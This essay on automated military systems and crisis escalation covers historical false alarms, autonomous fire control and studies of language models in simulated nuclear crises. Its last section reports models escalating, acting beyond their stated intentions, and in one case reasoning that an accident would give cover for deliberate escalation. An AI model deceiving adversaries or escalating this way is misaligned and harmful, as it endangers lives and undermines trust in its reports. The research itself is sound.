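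At 2:26 am on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) falsely showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. NORAD told SAC by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required an alert on any indication of attack. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display later showed submarine-launched ones.

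A 46-cent chip had failed in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending the other command posts a blank attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failed chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts doubted the data within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing, the sequence of launches made no sense, and different posts saw different attacks. The randomness of the fault helped them, since a fault that produced the same plausible attack everywhere would have left only the sensors to contradict it. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because officers had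 already started the procedure for a possible attack. The error returned on 6 June, when NORAD reran the system to find the cause, and crews started their engines again.

NORAD then changed the test message so it no longer resembled an attack report, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The old rule had let a single source trigger an alert, like the "any sensor" rule above, which had a 3 per cent false-alarm rate. SAC had accepted this because bombers had only minutes to escape and starting an engine is easy to reverse. A could likewise let a vessel in the strait turn away on one sensor's report but require independent confirmation before it fires.

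Official assessments of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the 1980 alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and only people could order a response. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan attributed the alarms to a badly designed organisation and argued that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he also argued that officials might have launched bombers or done worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The base-rate calculation supports this argument, because the officers' doubts were justified partly by how unlikely an attack was.

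Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the command posts could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of false data. They recommended that the commander who judges whether the country is under attack remain separate from the one who responds. A could apply this to its vessels by separating the software that classifies a contact from the software that decides whether to fire, so that firing can require more evidence than classification.

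### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer that processed satellite data reported that the United States had launched a missile. A few minutes later it reported several more launches, which met the system's definition of a missile attack. The warning went automatically to higher command centres. The crew of Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command post, found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but the visual image from the satellite did not show a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

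Petrov's explanation resembles the base-rate argument. He thought an attack without warning was unlikely and the United States would not begin one with only a few missiles. He also knew that the system, which had entered service nine months earlier, sometimes raised false alarms. Investigators reportedly concluded that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks they somewhat exaggerate the danger. Other officers would probably have recognised the error, and he has found no evidence that the general staff was preparing to act. Even if it had acted, the most serious step would have been a preliminary command that allowed the forces to receive a launch order. Soviet procedure then called for leaders to wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This delay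 was a safeguard that did not depend on one officer's judgement. Leaders could wait because Soviet planners expected enough missiles to survive an attack to allow retaliation.

A visual check is useful only if it does not share the computer's error. The image and the computer's report came from the same satellite system, but the flaw was in the processing, so the image could still contradict the report. If an AI system had cleaned up the image before Petrov saw it, it might have matched the report.

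### The USS Vincennes, 1988

In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes misread correct data from the ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles. On 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airfield. Aegis held data on the airliner's course, height and speed. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The captain ordered the crew to fire two missiles, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

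The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to show that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. The captain of the Vincennes was looking for evidence that he was not under attack from the aircraft, whereas Petrov had needed evidence that an attack was real. Some suspicion was reasonable because an attack was much more likely during a battle than it had been for Petrov, but that suspicion left the airliner little protection against a misread number.

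The human check on the data was the safeguard that failed, and the crew were not solely responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays that showed critical information about approaching targets and to test operators psychologically. False information about the aircraft also persisted after the battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe first told the public the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The Navy's inquiry later put it at 10,000 feet and climbing. A's first explanation of a mistaken shot could be just as wrong, and B might take it for a lie.

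### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its two crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry found that the Patriot software had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because of a fault in its own equipment. The battery was still waiting for the communications equipment that would have connected it to the wider air picture. Its operators accepted the software's classification. They had about a minute to decide and had trained to recognise threats rather than false alarms.

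Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In both shootdowns, the software mistook an aircraft for a missile before the battery fired. This is consistent with a flaw shared by many batteries, but two cases are not enough to establish one.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries. The system therefore had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, and even an error rate of one in a million would make a shootdown or two likely.

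The battery that hit the Tornado lacked outside information that a working link to a central air picture could have supplied. In 1979, by contrast, the central computers were wrong, and officers elsewhere corrected them using their own sensor data. This suggests that A should send information both ways, so that headquarters can question a vessel's report and a vessel can question an order to fire on a target that its own sensors do not detect.

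### AI in early warning

Supporters of AI in early warning hope that it will reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, and detect unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections that analysts might miss.

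If AI reduced each sensor's false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the errors stayed independent, an alarm that required two of the three sensors to agree would have a 25 per cent chance of being right, even with a prior probability of attack of one in a million. But if one AI program processed the data from all three sensors and falsely reported an attack once in 10,000 checks, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent. Most of the benefit would be lost because the sensors would share a source of error.

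Some of these benefits do not require AI. A simple program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the sensor data would have exposed the faulty chip immediately, and NORAD added checks of this kind after the 1980 alarms. AI is more useful for ambiguous signals, such as an unfamiliar infrared source, for which engineers cannot write a reliable rule in advance.

Critics reply that no country has recorded the event that matters most, a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train and test systems for one with simulations. Engineers can collect many examples of harmless signals, as NORAD's thousands of conferences show, and test launches provide real missile signatures. But even the false-alarm rate is hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that a system raises a false alarm less than once in 10,000 checks, testers would need about 30,000 independent checks without a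 false alarm, under conditions like those of a real crisis.

Agahi adds that AI may detect a launch correctly without understanding the political and military context that shows whether it is a threat. Petrov relied on this kind of context. Developers could give a system information about relations between the two countries, but an adversary planning a surprise attack would try to make relations look normal. It could also imitate the signals that the software treats as harmless or, to discredit the system, those that trigger false alarms. An adversary can time these errors for the worst moment, when a random sensor failure would occur only by chance.

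AI might also leave leaders with less time. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-enabled warfare will shorten the time for judgement, and that leaders under stress may trust AI outputs that are confident but wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. The Association considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. If software saves five minutes of analysis, a president could use them to consult advisers, but that time could be lost if commanders have already planned for a faster response.

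Unexplained outputs would make it harder for people to catch mistakes. In June 1980, officers could see that the number of reported missiles kept changing and that the sensors showed none. A system that reduced the evidence to a single message, such as "attack, 97 per cent", would hide both clues. Designers could display the sensor readings beside the AI's assessment and mark where they disagree. An officer would still need time to read them, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast might leave only a few minutes.

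## How an adversary reads the actions of machines

If one of A's vessels sinks one of B's, B's leaders have to judge whether anyone in A's government intended it, whereas an early-warning officer has to judge whether an attack is happening. Governments in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do. Kennedy could send a message through the blockade of Cuba because he approved each step and Soviet leaders had reason to think he had. A shot that nobody chose to fire conveys no intention, but the other side may be unable to tell it from a deliberate one.

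### Policy, rule or fault

Suppose the vessel was under free fire by rule when it fired. A's government may have decided to attack, in which case B should expect more attacks. Or the vessel may have correctly applied a rule that A's officers wrote weeks earlier, in which case B can infer what those officers thought then, but not what A's government wants today. Or the vessel's sensors or software may have failed, in which case B has learned only that A's equipment is unreliable.

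How strongly B should suspect that A chose to fire depends on how A controls its fleet. Suppose B thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that A has decided to open fire today. As before, each of A's 100 vessels has a one in 10,000 chance per day of firing by mistake. Under free fire, the fleet produces a mistaken shot on about 1 per cent of days, so a single shot should leave B about 50 per cent sure that A chose it. If A uses central fire control and headquarters rejects 99 in 100 mistaken shots, the same shot should leave B about 99 per cent sure.

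Central control helps A when it wants B to understand its actions. B could dismiss a warning shot as a glitch if it came from a fleet whose machines decide for themselves when to fire, but would be unlikely to if it knew that headquarters orders every shot. However, B would take headquarters' rare mistakes just as seriously.

B could wait for a second shot. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. Lin-Greenberg (2022) writes in *Wargame of Drones* that this nearly triggered American strikes. Kennedy held back, but said the United States should destroy the missile sites if the Soviets fired on more planes. In the strait, a second shot the next day would raise B's estimate from 50 to 99 per cent if A's errors are independent, but only to about 67 per cent if a shared software fault gives the fleet an even chance of firing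 again. B therefore learns less by waiting when all of A's vessels run one model, and it may lose another ship in the meantime.

Machines may also interpret an adversary's actions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study built around a wargame, observes that deterrence used to be largely a matter of people trying to understand other people, but now has additional pathways. B's officers may have to interpret A's software, and B's software may have to interpret A's officers or software. If A's commander slows his ships to show restraint, B's officers might understand the signal, while a program that processes only speed and range might classify the ships as easier targets.

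Wong and colleagues suggest studying past cases in which autonomous systems mistakenly engaged friendly or civilian targets, to learn about accidents with more advanced systems. They also recommend running more wargames and assessing how escalatory each new system and operating concept could be. Wargames can show how a misreading might happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would happen.

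### Blaming the machine

If A tells B that the shot was a malfunction, B will often have no way to check. A's words alone should not change B's estimate of the chance that A ordered the attack, because a government that had ordered it would say the same. To change that estimate, A has to do something that an attacker would usually avoid. Suppose B puts the chance at 50 per cent, and A then pulls its fleet back 20 kilometres. If an innocent government would do this in nine cases out of ten and an attacker in only one, B's estimate should fall to 10 per cent.

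Sometimes a state will want to accept an adversary's claim that a machine was to blame, whether or not it is true. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border that shoots down a Turkish jet carrying prominent politicians. Russia blames its autonomous targeting system, nobody can check, and Turkey demands American military action. The United States, which does not want to fight Russia, could treat the incident as a possible accident and press for inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes. He accepts that leaders might hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility.

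Records could help settle the matter. The Defense Science Board proposed in 2016 that autonomous systems carry an audit trail, like an aircraft's black box. Leys doubts that a report after the event would be much use if fighting had already begun, and in another of his scenarios the clash destroys both machines and their logs. Even if the logs survived, an adversary might suspect forgery, and sharing them might reveal how A's software picks targets. Leys also points out that a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable one, which gives a navy reason to keep its software hard to interpret.

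### Leaving something to chance

Uncertainty about who controls a weapon can also be useful for making threats. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance" to explain how a state could threaten a nuclear war that would destroy it too. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, illustrate it with his example of two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill both, and the other may give in to avoid the risk.

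Suppose A and B would each lose 100 units in a war, while A would lose 20 by backing down and B would lose 10. A side that stands firm loses nothing unless war follows. B should then back down if the risk of war exceeds 10 per cent, and A if it exceeds 20 per cent. A can therefore win by creating a risk of 15 per cent, without ever deciding to go to war. It could do this, for example, by switching its fleet from central fire control to letting each machine fire by rule. The threat would then depend on the mistaken shots that A's engineers try to prevent.

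The method fails if B misjudges the danger. If B thinks the risk is 5 per cent, it stands firm, and both sides run a 15 per cent risk of war for nothing. B may also be more determined than A supposes.

A more extreme approach is to remove one's ability to back down, which theorists call tying one's hands. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. Automation could have a similar effect, because a program carries out its instructions however disastrous the result, unless its designers have programmed it to take the result into account.

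For this to work, B has to know about the commitment and believe that A cannot cancel it. A could demonstrate the system or announce it publicly, but B may still suspect a hidden override. If both sides commit before either learns what the other has done, neither can swerve. If each independently has a 40 per cent chance of committing, the chance that both do is 16 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* emphasises leaders' reluctance to give up control over escalation. That reluctance is some protection against both sides committing.

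### The Estonia experiment

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear threats work for purposes other than self-defence. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that they do, and argued that this is because such threats are so hard to believe. The Soviet Union had built its Perimeter system to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether similar automation would make an aggressor's threats more believable.

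Schwartz and Horowitz set their scenario in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, people keep control of the launch, while in the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because it has not promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, whereas the United States, China, Britain and France have to some degree.

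In a September 2023 survey, 800 members of the British public read about a Russian threat to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed a line. About half read a version in which the threat was automated, and the rest read one in which humans controlled it. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use, if NATO crossed the line, 12.3 percentage points higher, and the risk of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the human-controlled version.

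A second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024 omitted a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read an initial version in which Putin gave NATO only a vague warning, then the other two versions in random order. *Out of the Loop*, the preprint of the study, reports their average answers.

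| | Vague warning | Explicit nuclear threat | Explicit and automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automating the threat made no significant difference to how likely MPs thought a nuclear attack or an accident was. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, or may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down from one.

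In an August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz report that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first of the three samples showed statistically significant results for both effects. Their research paper is more cautious, calling the results "somewhat inconsistent" and saying that the MPs' answers on credibility suggest only limited incentives to automate. Making the threat explicit raised the MPs' opposition by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, while automating it added only 0.18.

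Respondents also knew the system was switched on, which removed the main practical difficulty from the scenario. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken a real threat, and they leave non-nuclear threats to future research. They do not recommend that any state build such a system. The survey could not test the danger of mutual commitment either, since NATO had no automated system in the scenario and respondents only had to state a preference.

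### Lost machines and lost people

Automation may make threats more frightening, but it can also make losses easier to accept. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed wargames to test whether the absence of a crew explains such differences.

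He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as an American planning staff with 30 minutes to recommend a response. A fictional state, Katunia, had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

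All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended strikes. "We are not going to war over a Predator," the members of one team agreed. But the drone teams still worried that inaction would invite further attacks, and proposed measures such as fighter escorts, a show of force and condemnation at the United Nations.

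Seven teams are too few for firm conclusions, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If three of the seven would have recommended strikes regardless of which aircraft was lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be the three whose scenario included a dead crew. A survey experiment with 158 American officers supports the finding, as they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

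On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone that cost $130 million. Tension was already high after President Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran. Trump said it made a "big, big difference" that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyber attack rather than an air strike. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. Trump's words support that, but he may have had other reasons for restraint, and one case is not enough to tell how much each reason mattered.

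In his later book, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", as quoted in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. A government can respond to an attack on a drone without treating it as an attack on its people. It can also deny the loss more easily, because the attacker has no captured pilot to display. But he also notes that states may shoot down more drones if they expect a mild response, and that repeated losses could provoke a stronger reaction once they weaken a force. If B sank 60 of A's 100 vessels in a night, A would probably see it as the start of a war.

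### From remote control to autonomy

People fly these drones remotely, but the findings about how governments react to losing one should mostly apply to autonomous vessels, which also have no crew aboard. If B sinks a single uncrewed vessel, A's officers will probably recommend a milder response than if B had sunk a frigate.

The findings do not cover attacks by autonomous machines. If A's vessel kills 20 of B's sailors, B has lost people rather than a machine, whether or not anyone in A's navy chose the target. Lin-Greenberg's players also had half an hour to decide that losing a drone did not justify a war. Under free fire by rule, another vessel could reply within seconds, and it would respond more mildly to a lost drone than to a lost crew only if its programmers had written that difference into the rules.

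Leys considers a case in which an American fighter and four autonomous escorts fly through a zone that China claims, and a Chinese drone harasses them. One escort is too close to the fighter to shoot safely, so it rams the drone. Leys expects both governments to react more calmly than if a pilot had died. He notes that Americans barely reacted when China seized a US Navy underwater drone in December 2016, whereas Iran's detention of ten American sailors that January had caused an outcry. But he thinks such crises could become more frequent, because governments may send machines where they would not risk pilots.

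The total risk of war depends on how much removing crews changes the number of clashes and the chance that each one leads to war. Nobody has good estimates of either effect. If removing crews triples the number of clashes but makes each one a fifth as likely to lead to war, the risk falls by 40 per cent. If it triples the number of clashes but only halves the chance that each one leads to war, the risk rises by 50 per cent.

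Muted reactions to lost machines also weaken some promises to defend allies. American troops in South Korea could not stop a full invasion, but Schelling argued that their deaths would force the United States to respond. In another of Leys's scenarios, Congress wants to replace these troops with robotic sentries. South Korea might then doubt that Washington would fight over destroyed machines, and might even seek nuclear weapons. It would have some reason to worry, since none of the teams that lost a drone in Lin-Greenberg's games wanted to strike back.

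The United States could try to restore confidence by programming the sentries to attack if enough North Korean troops crossed the border. To convince South Korea that it would not call off the attack, it would have to program the sentries to cut contact with their commanders before attacking. A glitch or a large military exercise could then start a war that nobody could stop.

Using uncrewed weapons may instead make threats against a weaker state more credible. Leys imagines a president who promises air strikes if a dictator attacks a refugee camp. The dictator's air defences could shoot down crewed aircraft but not stealthy autonomous ones, so he has less reason to expect the president to hold back for fear of losing pilots.

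### What each side can prove

Schelling held that coercion requires credible assurances as well as credible threats. A state has little reason to hold back if it expects its adversary to attack anyway. In Leys's last scenario, the United States sends a few autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese naval ship they find in the South China Sea. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later they agree a ceasefire, but a submersible that has not received the news sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the submersibles, and China breaks off negotiations.

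Central fire control makes such a promise easier to believe, because a vessel that has lost contact does not shoot. If B knows that A's fleet works this way, A cannot plausibly blame a later attack on an order that did not get through. A's leaders have more to lose by breaking the promise, and B knows whom to hold responsible. But A also loses an excuse that might have helped both governments step back after a real malfunction.

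Under free fire by rule, A keeps that excuse and could use it to hide a deliberate attack, much as a state might deny a cyber attack. A ceasefire is also harder to prove. If three vessels have missed the recall, and each meets a target that triggers its rules on 5 per cent of days, the chance that ten days pass without a shot is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. Ten quiet days are therefore weak evidence that A has regained control of its whole fleet.

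B cannot see which arrangement A is using. If A announced that all its vessels would turn north at noon, and they did, B would know that their links to headquarters worked. But vessels under free fire can also obey an order to turn, so the manoeuvre would not show that they need permission to shoot.

Split authority would let B interpret a shot by what it was aimed at, provided A has announced the arrangement. B could then treat the interception of a missile as routine and an attack on a ship as a deliberate decision. Shots at boats that approach too fast would remain ambiguous. A could reduce the ambiguity by publishing the distance at which its vessels treat a boat as a threat, but B would then know how close it could safely come.

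## How language models behave in simulated crises

An officer in B's headquarters may soon ask a language model what A's shot meant and how to respond. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the Pentagon awarded a contract for Thunderforge, a prototype that would use language models to draft operational plans and wargame the alternatives. Researchers have tested such models in simulated crises, and the results seem to conflict. Models used or threatened nuclear weapons in nearly every game in one experiment, but chose to escalate in about one answer in 75 in another. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

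### The first experiments

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested language models in simulations where a single model played all eight fictional nations. A brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) lists five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the procedure. On each of 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A language model then summarised the results, and the summary became the starting point for the next day. All the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none reduced the tension over the course of a simulation. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers.

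A weakness of this design is that one model played all eight nations. Every nation therefore shared any tendency the model had to overreact, and their reactions could amplify each other, as in the feedback between two automated fleets.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and varied when the researchers changed the scenario. The human comparison is valuable because most later experiments compare models only with one another. Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

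### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a much more detailed experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had larger conventional forces.

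Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The model saw a description of each action but not the score Payne gave it. At the nuclear levels, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

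The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The figures for tactical use therefore represent 12, 11 and 9 of those 14, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

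Eight of the 30 available actions were conciliatory, ranging from a symbolic concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves, and less often once a side had crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use.

The gap between announcements and actions matters to an adversary trying to predict what a government advised by AI will do. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Between a nuclear demonstration and a limited nuclear strike, it went further than announced in 70 per cent of cases. An opponent that learned to trust Claude's early signals would have misjudged the later ones. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and it sometimes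 went further than announced even at low levels of escalation.

Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. In several of these games, Claude wrote that the opponent would mistake an accident for a deliberate act, and that this would be useful cover for escalating further. This supports the suspicion, discussed above, that a government might exploit a genuine malfunction.

### What happened in 95 per cent of the games

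All-out nuclear war occurred only three times in the games, but a reader of the press coverage could easily conclude that 95 per cent of them ended in nuclear war. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* is typical of that coverage.

Payne's paper gives the figure of 95 per cent for two different results. In 20 of the 21 games, both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. At least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use in 20 games as well. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as calling nuclear use "near-universal". The press release from King's College London says that tactical use was less common than threats but occurred in 95 per cent of games. Both statements can be true, because the first seems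 to count each model's games separately and the second counts a game if either side reached tactical use.

The category of tactical use is also too broad. It appears to include every action that Payne scored at 450 or higher, two of which are threats against an opponent's cities, not attacks. He reports three strategic threats that seem to have come before any nuclear use. Even if all three came from games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, weapons exploded in 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent. The headline figure may be somewhat too high, but nuclear use was still frequent.

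Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate. Gemini launched it on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The other two happened when the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's chosen moves, which were a final warning one step below all-out war in one game and a series of tactical strikes three steps below it in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these two wars as GPT-5.2's choices, which may have added to the confusion.

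The accident rule resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". If the accident rate is 10 per cent per turn, a side that repeats its final warning for five turns has a 41 per cent chance of starting the war it threatens.

### Deadlines and stakes

Nine of the games had no deadline and could run for 40 turns. The other 12 had a limit of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the end won. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. If those nine crossings had been distributed at random among its 14 games, there would have been about a 0.3 per cent chance of them including all eight deadline games. GPT-5.2's win rate against the other models rose from zero in open-ended games to 75 per cent in games with a deadline, while Claude's fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

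The deadline may not be the whole cause, because Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without deadlines. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack, a plot to overthrow the government and a winner-take-all contest for minerals. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. However, he mentions earlier rounds of the expected-attack scenario in which nothing enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 chose restraint. This suggests that the deadline mattered.

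A fixed last turn also removes one of the main reasons for restraint, because the opponent can no longer retaliate. Before one last-turn nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". When a real ultimatum expires, the opponent can still retaliate. The result is therefore a good reason to test an adviser both with and without time limits, but a weak basis for predicting what it would recommend as a real ultimatum ran out.

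### A game that rewarded escalation

The scoring rules gave the models another reason to escalate. After each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory. The wider the gap between the two actions, the more it gained. A lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The models did not see the scores of individual actions, but they saw the results of every earlier turn and could learn which actions gained territory.

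The reward for escalating could be large. In one game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points on the eleventh of 12 turns. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright, which required a swing of almost nine points.

No game could end in a negotiated settlement, and the victory conditions did not take civilian deaths into account. In a real crisis, a leader might withdraw from a disputed island in return for a promise, as Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. The models could offer such a withdrawal, but the rules would not have rewarded it. Their failure to concede is therefore weaker evidence of a fixed tendency than it first appears.

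Some briefings also encouraged escalation. One told both leaders that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate". Another said that, with the nation facing destruction, "all options must be considered".

However, the rules do not fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario that tested an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in that scenario, the game escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns.

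### Single questions about real states

In August 2026, researchers from CSIS and Scale AI, which also supplies language models to the Pentagon, published a very different test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which real state the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They gave every version to each of eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

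The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation answers. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest, although developers in China built both. Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

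The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The order of the options changed from run to run, but Jensen and colleagues found that an option's position had only small effects in these scenarios. Most of the variation probably comes from language models drawing each word at random from a set of likely ones.

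An officer who asks a model once would not see how its answers to the same prompt vary between runs. Of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations, 78 per cent came on prompts to which it gave a non-nuclear answer in at least one other run. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

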